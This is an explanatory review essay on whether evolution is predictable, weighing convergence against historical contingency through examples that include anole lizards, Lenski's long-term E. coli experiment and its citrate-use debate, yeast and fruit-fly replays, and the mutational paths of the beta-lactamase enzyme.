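After breaking with Gould in 1998, Conway Morris made convergence the centre of his account of evolution in *Life's Solution* (2003). The palaeontologist George McGhee added a long catalogue of examples in *Convergent Evolution* (2011). They argued that organisms in different times and places face the same problems, such as moving fast through water or forming an image from light. In their view, physics and geometry allow only a few good solutions, and lineages evolve them by natural selection from many starting points. Conway Morris wrote that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited", a line quoted by Blount and colleagues.

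On a fitness landscape, this would mean a few high peaks with uphill routes to them from almost everywhere. A forecaster could then largely ignore a lineage's history and predict its future from the problem it faces. McGhee applied the idea to other worlds, predicting that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise, an ichthyosaur, a swordfish or a shark. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, called evolution "remarkably predictable" and extended the argument to human-like intelligence.

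### Photosynthesis, eyes and lizards

Few complex traits have evolved independently as often as C4 photosynthesis. Plants capture carbon dioxide with an enzyme that sometimes binds oxygen instead, which wastes energy, especially in hot weather. C4 plants first bind the carbon into a four-carbon molecule, then release it deeper in the leaf, where the enzyme works. This keeps carbon dioxide plentiful around the enzyme, so the plants can open their pores less and lose less water. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (Scossa, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) gives at least 61 independent origins for C4 and at least 66 for CAM, in which plants take in carbon dioxide mainly at night. Almost all of these lineages now live in dry regions, which suggests that saving water is a large part of the advantage.

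A camera eye has a single lens that focuses light onto a retina. The philosophers Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, list such eyes in vertebrates, molluscs, arthropods, cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish), and some single-celled organisms, which makes at least five origins.

Caribbean anoles are the best-known case of a whole set of species converging. On Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, these lizards have evolved into similar specialists for different parts of a tree. Lizards that live on twigs, for example, have short legs, while those low on the trunk have long ones. Biologists recognise six main types, four of which occur on all four islands. In 1998 Jonathan Losos and colleagues concluded from the lizards' family tree that the types had mostly evolved separately on each island. Blount and colleagues report that lizards evolved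 shorter legs when researchers forced them to use narrow perches, which supports the link between legs and perches.

### The missing denominator

A list of a trait's repeated origins includes only the lineages that evolved it. According to *On the Limits of Diversity* (Klimentidis 2012), McGhee's book has a table for each trait showing the lineages that converged on it. To calculate repeatability, biologists would also need to know how many lineages faced the same conditions without evolving the trait.

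Blount and colleagues use sabre teeth to illustrate the problem. These long stabbing canines evolved at least three times in the Carnivora (the order that includes cats and dogs), once in the creodonts (an extinct group of meat-eating mammals) and once among South American marsupials. Five origins would mean a repeatability of 83% if six lineages faced the same conditions, but only 1% if five hundred did. Nobody can choose between these figures without knowing what prey, rivals and habitats other extinct predators had.

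For eyes, biologists have at least a rough idea of how many lineages failed to converge. Powell and Mariscal note that most lineages with simple eyespots, about 70 of them, have never evolved a distinct lens. But some of those animals may have had little use for a sharp image, and so did not face the same problem. Biologists could explain away any failure like this. If they exclude every lineage without sabre teeth on the ground that its conditions must have been different, repeatability rises to 100% no matter how evolution works, so they need to decide which conditions count before they look at the outcomes.

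An outcome that is unlikely in any one lineage can still be likely to occur somewhere. If each of 500 lineages independently had a 1% chance of evolving sabre teeth, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Powell and Mariscal therefore deny that a long list of lineages that failed to evolve a feature would save Gould's thesis. As they read him, Gould claimed that many important features would almost never appear in other histories of life, not that they would be rare within each history. For predicting whether a particular lineage will evolve sabre teeth, however, the relevant probability is still 1%.

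### Whether repeated origins are independent

The 99% figure assumes that the lineages are independent, as does any argument that treats repeated origins as repeated experiments. If the lineages are closely related, ten origins of the same trait may reflect what they inherited from their common ancestor more than the selection pressure they faced.

Powell and Mariscal build their analysis on this point, and Powell developed it further in a 2020 book. They use "Gouldian repetition" for cases where selection acts repeatedly on inherited machinery that could easily have been different. Crustaceans, for example, have repeatedly turned their front walking legs into feeding limbs by using the same inherited developmental pathways. Gould used this example too, and we should expect such cases if his view is right. Powell and Mariscal reserve "true convergence" for repetition that does not depend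 on such an accident of ancestry, and only this kind can support general laws about which forms will evolve.

By this standard, the anoles are a poor test of Gould's claim, although Losos and Beatty both took them as evidence against it. All the lizards began with much the same body and development, so the islands show how anoles evolve in trees, but not how an arbitrary animal would. The anoles are still useful for forecasting, because someone who knew those of three islands could have made good guesses about those of the fourth.

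The number of origins is a poor guide to how widely a prediction applies. Several of the most frequent outcomes depend on other organisms that might never have evolved:

| Feature | Independent origins | What a rerun would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Insects and spiders that mimic ants | More than 70 | Ants |
| Flowers specialised for beetles | More than 20 | Flowers and beetles |
| Flowers specialised for nectar-feeding birds | Nearly 20 | Flowers and such birds |
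| Ears with a vibrating drum | More than 20 in insects, and separately in vertebrates | Animals that benefit from hearing |
| Camera eyes | At least 5 | Cells that detect light |

Powell and Mariscal regard camera eyes as some of the strongest evidence against Gould, even though such eyes are known to have evolved far fewer times than ant mimicry. Their reasons are that light is everywhere, the laws of optics do not vary, and the animals with these eyes are very distantly related. The main objection is that a gene called *Pax6* helps to start eye development in animals as different as insects and mammals, so their eyes may not have evolved independently. Powell and Mariscal reply that the gene does not determine the arrangement of lens and retina that makes the eyes similar. The common ancestor probably had light-sensitive cells but no complex eye. Because those cells may have originated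 only once, the evidence supports only the claim that complex eyes are likely to evolve in animals that already have light-sensitive cells. Nobody knows how likely the cells themselves were to evolve.

How predictable an outcome is also depends on how precisely someone describes it. Almost any animal will evolve some way of coping with heat and cold, but predicting this gives very little information, whereas predicting blubber would be informative and much riskier. McGhee's forecast for Europa combines a safe claim with a risky one. Squid and sharks are both streamlined, so fast swimmers elsewhere probably would be too, and Gould would hardly have disagreed. The closer resemblance between porpoises, ichthyosaurs and fishes occurs only among vertebrates, so it gives little reason to expect anything like a porpoise where there are no vertebrates.

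### Different solutions to the same problem

Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both eat grubs that live inside wood. A woodpecker hammers a hole with its beak and pulls the grub out with a long, bristly tongue. An aye-aye gnaws a hole with chisel-like teeth and uses a long, thin finger. Birds have no teeth or fingers and primates have no beak, so each lineage adapted the body parts it had. A biologist could cite the pair as convergence in ecological role or as divergence in anatomy. Someone who knew only that wood contained grubs might have predicted that an animal would evolve to extract them, but not which body parts it would use.

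Birds and primates diverged long ago, but close relatives can also evolve different solutions to the same problem. Ord (2026), in *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, describes three kinds of small fish whose females prefer large males. Growing a larger body has disadvantages, and the males have instead evolved ways to look bigger. Male swordtails have a long tail extension, male sailfin mollies have a huge back fin, and male mosquitofish have an enlarged mating fin. When researchers showed female mollies videos of male mollies with a sword digitally added, the females preferred them to ordinary males. A sword would apparently have worked for mollies too, so the females' preference alone cannot explain why mollies evolved a large back fin instead.

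Animal signals may often allow several good solutions in this way. Ord finds surprisingly few well-established cases of convergence among them, though nobody yet knows whether such cases are rare or biologists have not looked hard enough. There are some exceptions, such as the foot-waving threat displays that have evolved at least six times in frogs living in noisy places.

Blount and colleagues offer New Zealand as a test on a larger scale. Apart from bats, it had no native land mammals, and its animals came to differ greatly from those elsewhere. They included moas (enormous flightless birds that ate plants), kiwis, giant eagles, flightless wrens, flightless parrots, meat-eating parrots, giant relatives of crickets, and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground.

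Conway Morris could reply that moas filled much the same role as deer or antelope, and that New Zealand was not a rerun of a continent because it began with different lineages. But his theory says that selection should overcome differences in ancestry, and in New Zealand it did so only at the level of broad ecological roles. The result fits Beatty's sense of contingency as causal dependence, because it depended on which animals reached the islands. Knowing the climate and vegetation would not have been enough to predict a kiwi. The New Zealand case does not show that a second New Zealand with the same founders would have turned out differently.

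Blount and colleagues also list organisms with no close counterpart, including elephants, octopuses, chameleons, the platypus, humans and their extinct relatives, and *Welwitschia*, a desert plant with only two leaves. An essay in Nautilus discusses whether such species are unique because their environments are. That seems unlikely for the platypus, which feeds in ordinary streams. Neither a list of unique organisms nor a list of convergent ones can settle the dispute, because neither gives the number of cases in which convergence could have occurred. Whether an organism counts as unique also depends on the feature chosen, since an elephant is unique in having a trunk but not in being a very large plant-eater.

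### Why old innovations may look unique

In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued that some features that seem to have evolved only once are so old that the evidence of other origins may have been lost. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he reviewed 23 innovations that biologists thought were unique, among them the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, together with 55 others for comparison. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* reports that unique innovations became more common further back in time and repeated ones less common. Vermeij attributed this mainly to lost information. A lineage that evolved a feature a billion years ago, produced a few species and died out may have left no evidence that it existed.

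Suppose, for illustration, that a feature evolved ten times, and each origin had a 10% chance of leaving fossils or living descendants that biologists could recognise. None of the ten would leave such evidence about 35% of the time, and exactly one would about 39% of the time. Among the features with this history that biologists knew about, roughly 60% would therefore appear to have evolved only once.

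The argument weakens the case for contingency but does little to strengthen the case for convergence, because missing evidence is equally compatible with ten lost origins and with none. Vermeij nevertheless expected that photosynthesis, seeds, mineralised bones and even human language would reappear if evolution were rerun, though at other times and in somewhat different forms.

A feature could also look unique because its first appearance kept it from evolving again. Organisms capture energy from light with two unrelated systems, one based on chlorophyll and the other on retinal, a substance related to vitamin A. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) proposes that these two systems filled the available ways of life early on. Any later system would have faced established competitors, as mammals did in the age of dinosaurs. If so, the lack of further origins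 does not show that capturing light is hard to evolve. But which system came to dominate might still have depended on which arrived first.

Biologists have generally inferred that such one-off innovations were improbable, according to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. But an innovation may also appear unique because evidence of its other origins was lost, or because early competitors kept it from evolving again. To decide between these explanations, researchers need a group with a long and fairly complete fossil record, such as shelled molluscs.

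In a 2026 study of molluscs, Vermeij and colleagues dated the first appearance of 96 traits. UC Davis reports that 46 of them arose in the group's first 96 million years and the other 50 in the following 444 million. New traits appeared about four times as fast in the early period, and many of them later evolved again in other molluscs. Smaller bursts of new traits followed mass extinctions, as one would expect if established species usually hold newcomers back. Vermeij now says that the earliest events in a history are unique and that later ones repeat, giving early uniqueness more weight than he did in 2006. Part of the slowdown may be unavoidable, because a trait can be new only once. If the number of useful traits is limited, first appearances must become rarer even if evolution works the same way throughout.

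### What makes convergence more likely

Biologists have recently begun to ask why some lineages converge more than others, and they usually point to relatedness. Blount and colleagues find that populations of one species, or of closely related species, tend to evolve in similar ways more often than distant relatives do, and experiments with microbes provide tentative support. When two lineages evolve the same trait independently, the same gene is also more likely to be involved if they are closely related.

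In *Ecology drives the degree of convergence*, Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026) compared relatedness and similarity of habitat as predictors of convergence. They studied 10 lineages of livebearing fishes, from the same family as swordtails and mollies, that had independently colonised springs rich in hydrogen sulfide, a gas that disrupts energy production in cells. The lineages span more than 40 million years of divergence. The team compared them with 10 closely related lineages from nearby water without the gas.

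Researchers measured the activity of 11,390 genes in the gills of 118 fish. For each of the 45 possible pairs of spring lineages, they counted the genes whose activity had shifted relative to fish from ordinary water, and the counts ranged from 0 to 412. They then compared the springs by temperature, acidity, salt content, oxygen, sulfide and 19 measures of climate.

Pairs of fish lineages from more similar springs had converged more. The estimated effect of habitat difference was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.51 to −0.17. For evolutionary distance the interval ran from −0.22 to 0.44, so the data gave no sign that close relatives converged more, although they could not exclude a modest effect. If two sulfide springs differ in temperature and acidity, their fishes have adapted to somewhat different conditions. Some differences between lineages that look like accidents may therefore be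 responses to conditions that biologists had overlooked.

This design also partly supplies the missing denominator, because Tobler and colleagues counted the pairs that did not converge as well as those that did. But they could not count populations that entered a spring and died out. The 45 pairs also come from only seven springs, one of them very unlike the rest. Some of the changes in gene activity might be direct reactions to the water instead of evolved differences, though work on one of the species suggests most are inherited.

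Evolution may be unusually predictable in response to hydrogen sulfide. The poison disrupts a process that nearly all animals share, and the fishes already had the ancient pathway that animals use to break it down. Genes in that pathway were among those that shifted in the most pairs, and a few genes shifted in up to 38 of the 45 pairs. Fish in a toxic spring also have few ways to survive the poison, whereas a male fish can look large in several ways. Relatedness might matter more in other tissues or for problems with more possible solutions.

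Even here, convergence did not extend to every level. Three of the species live in the same spring and have very similar patterns of gene activity, but comparisons of their genomes found little sign that they had evolved through the same genetic changes. Similarly, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent evolution in angiosperms adapted to cold climates*, report that many plant lineages that adapted to frost had changes in the same or similar functional pathways but rarely had identical changes in a protein.

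Plants also show how hard it can be to establish that a shared problem caused a shared trait. Soft-stemmed plants that die back in winter are especially common in cold places, and many lineages evolved this form separately. But by one estimate, 58% of soft-stemmed species acquired the form before their lineages met frost. Other researchers dispute the method behind that estimate. If the figure is roughly right, many of these plants could move into cold regions because they already had the form, rather than evolving it in response to frost.

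The complexity of a phenotype may help determine whether lineages evolve it by the same genetic means. Jiang, Pennell and Sallan (2026), in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, simulated the evolution of a new body part controlled by 50 regulatory genes, which turn other genes up or down. Each trait under selection acts like an equation that the regulators' activities must satisfy. If the activities of two genes must add up to 10, then 1 and 9 will work, and so will 5 and 5. If the first must also exceed the second by 2, only 6 and 4 will work. With 50 regulators, countless combinations work when selection acts on a few traits, but generally at most one works when it acts on 50.

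The team ran 20 lineages under each set of conditions. Among lineages that had drifted apart before selection began, those selected for simple outcomes stayed different in their gene activity, while those selected for complex outcomes became much more alike. This convergence was weaker when the regulators' effects could also evolve. Highly complex outcomes were also harder to reach, and the lineages' average fitness fell noticeably once selection acted on more than about 20 traits.

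These results suggest another reason why distantly related animals might use the same genes, such as *Pax6*, in their eyes. Few combinations of regulators may be able to build a complex organ, so selection could lead separate lineages to the same ones. Ancestry still matters in the model, because every simulated lineage inherits the same 50 regulators. Jiang and colleagues also gave all the lineages the same target, so the simulations cannot show how often real lineages face the same problem or how likely a complex organ is to evolve.

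Plant chemistry offers some evidence on that last question. Scossa and colleagues observe that caffeine, a fairly simple molecule that plants can make in a few steps, has evolved in scattered lineages. Paclitaxel and vinblastine, two cancer drugs that plants make through long and intricate pathways, occur in very few. But C4 photosynthesis is also complex, and it has evolved at least 61 times. This may be because plants can build it largely from enzymes they already have, so the number of new steps a lineage needs may matter more than the complexity of the finished trait.

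## Laboratory replays with microbes, 1995 to 2026

In a laboratory, biologists can count every run of an experiment, whereas in nature they seldom know how many lineages faced a problem without evolving the usual solution. They can also start every run from the same ancestor, which Gould thought was impossible. Most of these experiments use microbes, because a flask holds millions and they go through several generations a day. Many also reproduce asexually, so a single cell can found any number of genetically identical populations. Researchers can freeze samples along the way and revive them years later.

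### Three designs

Blount and colleagues describe three basic designs for replay experiments. In one, the parallel replay, identical populations evolve side by side under identical conditions. This design tests for contingency in Beatty's sense of unpredictability.

An analytic replay begins after a population has evolved something of interest. Researchers thaw samples frozen at several points in its history, let each evolve again, and record how often the same outcome recurs. If it recurs more often from later samples, something in the intervening generations made it more likely. Blount and colleagues consider this design the closest to Gould's thought experiment.

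A historical difference experiment tests for causal dependence on the past. Populations first evolve separately, in the laboratory or in the wild. Researchers then move them all to one new environment and see whether they become alike.

### Twelve populations of *E. coli*

The best-known parallel replay began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. According to *The Forever Experiment* by Darwin's Spectre, he chose 12 because his shaking machine held only 12 flasks. Every day, researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to fresh medium containing a small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations. The experiment has now passed 80,000 generations.

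In their review, written after about 65,000 generations, Blount and colleagues report that all 12 populations had evolved much higher fitness, faster growth and larger cells. Beneficial mutations had accumulated in many of the same genes, though seldom at the same position in the DNA. But six populations had evolved much higher mutation rates, and in many of the 12, two or more lineages coexisted. Small differences in fitness between populations also persisted, which suggests that they were climbing different fitness peaks. Even so, someone who had watched one population could have predicted the general course of most of the others.

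Predicting which lineage will win within a population can be harder, even after measuring each lineage's fitness. In one of the 12 populations, an early lineage died out although it was fitter than the one that eventually replaced it. Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from four early clones to find out why. They found that the eventual winners were more likely to produce mutations with large benefits, because of epistasis between mutations at two places in the genome.

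### From glucose to maltose

In 1995 Travisano and colleagues published the first experiment designed to measure how much a population's history affects its later evolution. As Blount and colleagues describe it, the team took a clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on another sugar, maltose.

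The 12 clones had adapted about equally well to glucose, but through different mutations with different side effects on maltose. Their fitness on maltose therefore varied greatly at first. After 1,000 generations the populations had converged to similar fitness. Poorly adapted populations usually improve faster than well-adapted ones, which helps explain why the gap closed so quickly.

Several later experiments also found that fitness converged after a move to new conditions, although genetic differences often remained. But the maltose experiment was a fairly easy test of whether selection can overcome history, because the populations had been apart for only 2,000 generations, all in the same environment.

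### The population that evolved to use citrate

The flasks also contain citrate, at about 12 times the concentration of glucose. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) trace the high concentration to a 1950 recipe, which used a large dose because citrate made penicillin more lethal to the bacteria. Later laboratories used the recipe for other purposes and kept the citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot use citrate when oxygen is present, because it makes CitT, the protein that carries citrate into the cell, only when oxygen is absent. Any cell that could use citrate with oxygen present would have a large food supply to itself.

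After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use citrate when oxygen is present. A mutation had duplicated a stretch of DNA containing the *citT* gene and placed one copy next to a genetic switch that is on in the presence of oxygen. The first mutants gained little, because the CitT transporter expels a useful molecule, such as succinate, for every citrate it brings in. A further mutation switched on a second transporter, DctA, which recovers the lost succinate. By about 33,000 generations, some descendants could use all the citrate in the flask, and the population grew several-fold. None of the other 11 populations has evolved the trait.

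Zachary Blount and colleagues set out two possible explanations for this rarity: the trait might require a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might depend on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. To test these, they restarted the population from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. If a single rare mutation were the whole explanation, early and late samples should have been equally likely to evolve the trait.

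Citrate use evolved again only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* notes that later samples produced citrate users more often in all three sets of replays. The population's history had made the trait more likely, but citrate use still evolved rarely, even from the late samples.

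The original 12 runs give only a rough idea of how probable the trait was at the outset, because one success in 12 is statistically compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%. The restarts are more informative because they compare different stages of one history under the same conditions.

### Why the timing mattered

Leon and colleagues investigated what had changed by generation 20,000. They inserted an active copy of *citT* into bacteria from different stages of the population's history, then made each altered strain compete against an otherwise identical one without it. They expected the insertion to become more beneficial as the helpful earlier mutations accumulated. Its effect instead changed direction twice:

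| Stage of the population's history | Effect of active *citT* on fitness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early samples | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| From 29,000 generations | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

The first step towards citrate use was thus probably slightly beneficial from the start, but competition from other beneficial mutations hindered its spread. Lenski's bacteria reproduce without sex, so two beneficial mutations in different cells cannot come together in one descendant. Suppose one cell gains 1.7% from citrate while another gains 10% from a mutation that speeds its growth on glucose. The citrate user will outgrow its unmutated relatives but lose to the other mutant. Early in the experiment, many mutations improved growth on glucose by more than 1.7%,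 and they arose more often than the particular rearrangements that activate *citT*.

By 10,000 generations, the lineage had acquired other mutations that made active *citT* harmful. Leon and colleagues suspect that the harm came from a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that affects how the cell handles energy. Further mutations, some of which improved growth on the waste product acetate, probably removed the harm. Adaptation had also slowed by then, because the population had acquired most of the large improvements. By 29,000 generations, a gain of 2.4% was among the best still available, so a weak citrate user could survive long enough to acquire the mutation that activated DctA.

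Adaptation has slowed in all 12 populations, so competition from better mutations should no longer hold citrate users back as much in any of them. The genetic part of the explanation may differ between populations. All 12 have mutations in *nadR*, which may have made the citrate step harmful in the others too. Leon and colleagues think mutations in *gltA* may have helped to remove this harm, but among the other populations that kept the original low mutation rate, such mutations have persisted in only one. Leon and colleagues think that citrate use could still evolve in the other populations if the right mutations arise.

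After this unlikely start, evolution became more repeatable. In *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020) let citrate-using bacteria evolve for another 2,500 generations. They found many parallel mutations in separate populations, although the fitness of some populations appeared to decline.

### Was the delay an artefact?

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, argued that citrate use had been rare only because of the way Lenski ran his experiment. They grew *E. coli* either with citrate as its only food or with a little glucose or glycerol that soon ran out, and transferred the latter cultures weekly instead of daily. Under this direct selection, only cells that could use citrate could keep growing. They isolated 46 independent citrate users. The first weak ones appeared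 after as few as 12 generations, and efficient ones after fewer than 100. Because starving cells divide slowly, the mutants took from about three weeks to several months to appear. The team sequenced four of the mutants and found the same kinds of changes as in Lenski's population, affecting *citT* and *dctA*.

The most direct comparison used Lenski's ancestral strain in a medium equivalent to his. With weekly transfers, citrate users appeared within 63 days. They used citrate only weakly, but Lenski's population had taken about 15 years to produce similar cells.

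Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, proposed a mechanism for the difference. A cell may first acquire extra copies of the *citT* region, which help it slightly when only citrate is left. These copies are unstable and probably slow growth on glucose. In Lenski's experiment, each short period without glucose ends with a hundredfold dilution and fresh glucose, so the slightly improved cells may lose their advantage before they can improve further. On this account, the trait evolved late because selection for it came in short pulses, and no earlier mutations were necessary.

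Blount and Lenski replied in an essay on Lenski's blog (Sandwalk 2016), and Leon and colleagues answered the objection again in 2018. If bacteria have only citrate for days or weeks, those that cannot use it cannot reproduce. Activating *citT* then helps in any genetic background, and mutations that improve growth on glucose do not compete with it. In Lenski's flasks, growth stops for only about 16 to 18 hours a day. Direct selection would therefore hide the effects of earlier mutations even if those mutations mattered a great deal under daily transfers.

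How long the bacteria starve clearly affects how fast they evolve citrate use, but it cannot explain why later samples evolved it more often in Blount's restarts, since early and late samples went through the same conditions.

The dispute resumed after Root-Bernstein and Bernstein published a computer model of Lenski's experiment and discussed the citrate trait. Minnich and Hovde (2025) responded in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that the trait did not depend on rare earlier mutations. In 2016 they and Van Hofwegen had written that Lenski's experiments "negate Gould's theory of contingency". Minnich and Hovde now said the theory might be true, but not in this case.

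Their letter put more weight on the strain. Lenski's bacteria are *E. coli* B, which has a small deletion in *dcuS*, a gene that helps to switch on DctA. This gene works in the common laboratory strain K-12, so only *citT* has to change. Minnich and Hovde predict that if Lenski had used K-12, all 12 populations would probably have evolved citrate use quickly. For his strain, they estimate the chance that one cell acquires both necessary changes at about one in 100 trillion. Roughly 100 trillion cells had lived in the experiment by the time the trait evolved, so they see no need for another explanation for the delay.

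On this estimate, a search of 8.4 trillion ancestral cells would have only about an 8% chance of finding such a double mutant, so Blount's failure with the ancestor is no evidence against Minnich and Hovde. The evidence against them is that later samples succeeded, because a constant probability would have made early and late samples equally likely to succeed.

The broken gene also fits one of Beatty's two senses of contingency. If K-12 would evolve citrate use in every flask and Lenski's strain does so in one of 12, the outcome depends causally on the ancestor. Minnich and Hovde would then be right that someone who knows the strain and the transfer schedule can predict the trait, but that person would need to know about a five-base deletion in a gene unrelated to growth on glucose.

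### How far selection can overcome history

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, including bacteria, viruses, and single-celled and multicellular eukaryotes. Thirty-five studies used parallel replays, five used analytic replays, and 14 compared populations with different histories; a few used more than one design. They chose the studies for variety and did not combine the results statistically, so the survey gives no overall rate of repeatability.

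Most, but not all, of the parallel replays produced broadly similar changes. Collins and Bell let five identical populations of algae evolve in air rich in carbon dioxide and found two very different responses. Evolution can also depend on changes in another species. Meyer and colleagues found that a virus evolved a new way to infect *E. coli* only after certain mutations had arisen in the bacteria.

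Experiments on populations with different histories gave mixed results. Among 230 yeast strains bred from two very different parents, adaptation largely erased the initial differences in fitness. But two closely related forms of the virus φ6 differed markedly in how much further they could adapt. *E. coli* strains from different host animals also adapted to a glucose medium at different rates, and their initial fitness did not fully explain the variation.

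From such cases, Blount and colleagues conclude that populations end up less alike under selection if they have been apart for longer or have lived in more different environments. This agrees with the tendency in nature for close relatives to converge more often than distant ones. The evidence is still limited because laboratory populations have usually been apart for a very short time by evolutionary standards, though researchers have begun to study longer histories using reconstructed ancient proteins.

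A rugged fitness landscape could explain the pattern, since populations that have drifted far apart are more likely to be near different peaks. But Blount and colleagues warn that this reasoning can be circular. Biologists often see populations end up in different places, infer that the landscape is rugged, and then use the ruggedness to explain the different outcomes.

Recent history may also be a better basis for prediction than distant ancestry. In *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, Smith, Smith and colleagues found that both affected bacterial fitness, but only recent history produced predictable patterns.

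Populations can evolve in similar ways even when their evolution depends on history. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both parallelism and frequent historical contingency, in which a mutation is beneficial only after certain others have occurred. Both findings can hold if every population acquires the earlier mutations first.

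### Two yeasts after 10,000 generations

One experiment compared fission yeast and budding yeast, which have evolved separately for far longer than Lenski's populations. The two species share about 4,500 of their roughly 6,000 genes, but the genes are in an entirely different order along their chromosomes. In *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts*, N'Guessan, Wang and colleagues (2026) let fission yeast evolve for 10,000 generations in the conditions an earlier study had used for budding yeast, a sugary medium with little oxygen. Contamination or pipetting errors eliminated five of the 15 original populations.

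All ten surviving populations became fitter, often in similar ways. Nineteen genes had mutations that spread through at least two populations. One of them, *pyk1*, which affects how the cell breaks down sugar, had such mutations in five. Seven of the ten populations also became more sensitive to hydrogen peroxide, apparently as a harmful side effect of adapting to low oxygen. Wild fission yeasts have mutations with similar effects on *pyk1*, so some of these changes are not limited to the laboratory.

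The two species adapted mainly through different genes. Budding yeast had adapted mainly through genes involved in making adenine (a component of DNA), in mating, and in a signalling system called Ras. Fission yeast did not commonly adapt through any of these. It also gained less fitness, although it started out less well adapted and so might have been expected to improve faster. N'Guessan and colleagues suggest that contingency may explain part of the contrast.

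Someone who knew the two strains well could have predicted some of it. The budding yeast began with a defect in an adenine gene that made a toxic substance build up in its cells, and mutations in other adenine genes relieved the problem. The fission yeast had no such defect. It also does not use its mating genes in rich medium, so it would gain little by disabling them.

But knowledge of one species could also mislead researchers about another. In budding yeast, mutations in the Ras system increase the activity of the enzyme that *pyk1* encodes. The researchers first assumed that the *pyk1* mutations in fission yeast had the same effect, but their measurements of gene activity suggested that the mutations reduced it instead.

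### Reversed selection in fruit flies

The strongest recent claim against contingency comes from fruit flies rather than microbes. In *Beyond fixation* (2026), Arnold, Greenspan and colleagues used populations long selected to reproduce either early, on a 10-day cycle, or late, on a 28-day cycle. Some of the early-reproducing populations had been selected this way for about 1,200 generations. The team switched ten populations of each kind to the opposite cycle.

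After about 51 generations on the late cycle, or 143 on the early one, the switched flies' death rates at different ages did not differ significantly from those of flies that had long lived on that cycle. Their larvae's development speed converged too. Of the roughly 1.4 million variable genetic sites the team examined, about 600,000 had changed differently under the two regimes. By the end, no site differed significantly between the switched populations and the long-established ones.

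Arnold and colleagues conclude that this convergence "argues strongly against a dominant role for historical contingency" in long-term genetic outcomes. They think the populations reached the same state from opposite starting points because selection acted on variants that all of them still carried. Many of these variants had become so rare in the early-reproducing flies that ordinary sequencing missed them. When the team sequenced one population more thoroughly, they found rare variants at about 24,000 of the 214,000 sites that had seemed to have no variation left.

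At about 38,000 sites, the team found no variation in any of the ten early-reproducing populations before the switch. Variants later became detectable at each of these sites in at least six of the populations, and at 72% of the sites in all ten. The team had selected these sites because they responded to the switch, which makes the response look more consistent than it would at random sites. But drift alone could hardly have raised the same variants in so many separate populations.

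The experiment shows that hundreds of generations of selection need not have lasting effects, at least when the earlier variants survive. It does not test the kind of contingency that delayed citrate use in Lenski's bacteria, which started with no variation and had to wait for every mutation. The flies all descended from one original population, and each experimental population had only about a thousand flies, too few for new mutations to contribute much in the time available. If the early-reproducing flies had lost the variants that favour late reproduction, they too would have had to wait for mutations, and different populations might have returned by different routes or not at all.

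## Which mutational paths are open: protein experiments, 2006 to 2026

An evolution experiment shows which mutational paths its populations took, but not which others they could have taken. For a single protein, biologists can identify those other paths by building the intermediate versions and testing each one.

### Five mutations in 120 orders

Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied mutational paths in beta-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations in its gene together raise resistance to one such drug, cefotaxime, about 100,000-fold. Four of them each change one of the enzyme's amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the fifth makes the cell produce more of the enzyme.

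The five mutations can occur one at a time in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Each mutation is either present or absent, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 versions of the gene. The team built all 32, put them into *E. coli* and measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop the bacteria growing. Resistance rose at every step in only 18 of the 120 orders. In the other 102, at least one mutation reduced resistance or made no clear difference, so selection for resistance would not have favoured it at that point.

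The mutations G238S and M182T show how epistasis closes a path:

| Version of the gene | Cefotaxime needed to stop growth (micrograms per millilitre) |
|---|---|
| Neither mutation | 0.088 |
| M182T only | 0.063 |
| G238S only | 1.4 |
| Both | 32 |

G238S helps the enzyme break down cefotaxime but makes the enzyme less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes the enzyme more stable. On its own, M182T does not raise resistance, and the small drop in the table is within measurement error. When G238S is already present, M182T raises resistance 23-fold.

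The 18 open paths are not equally likely. Weinreich and colleagues assumed that each mutation spreads through the population before the next one arises. Under that assumption, half of all runs should follow four paths if every beneficial step is equally probable, or two if larger improvements are more likely to spread. They concluded that a replay of protein evolution "might be surprisingly repetitive".

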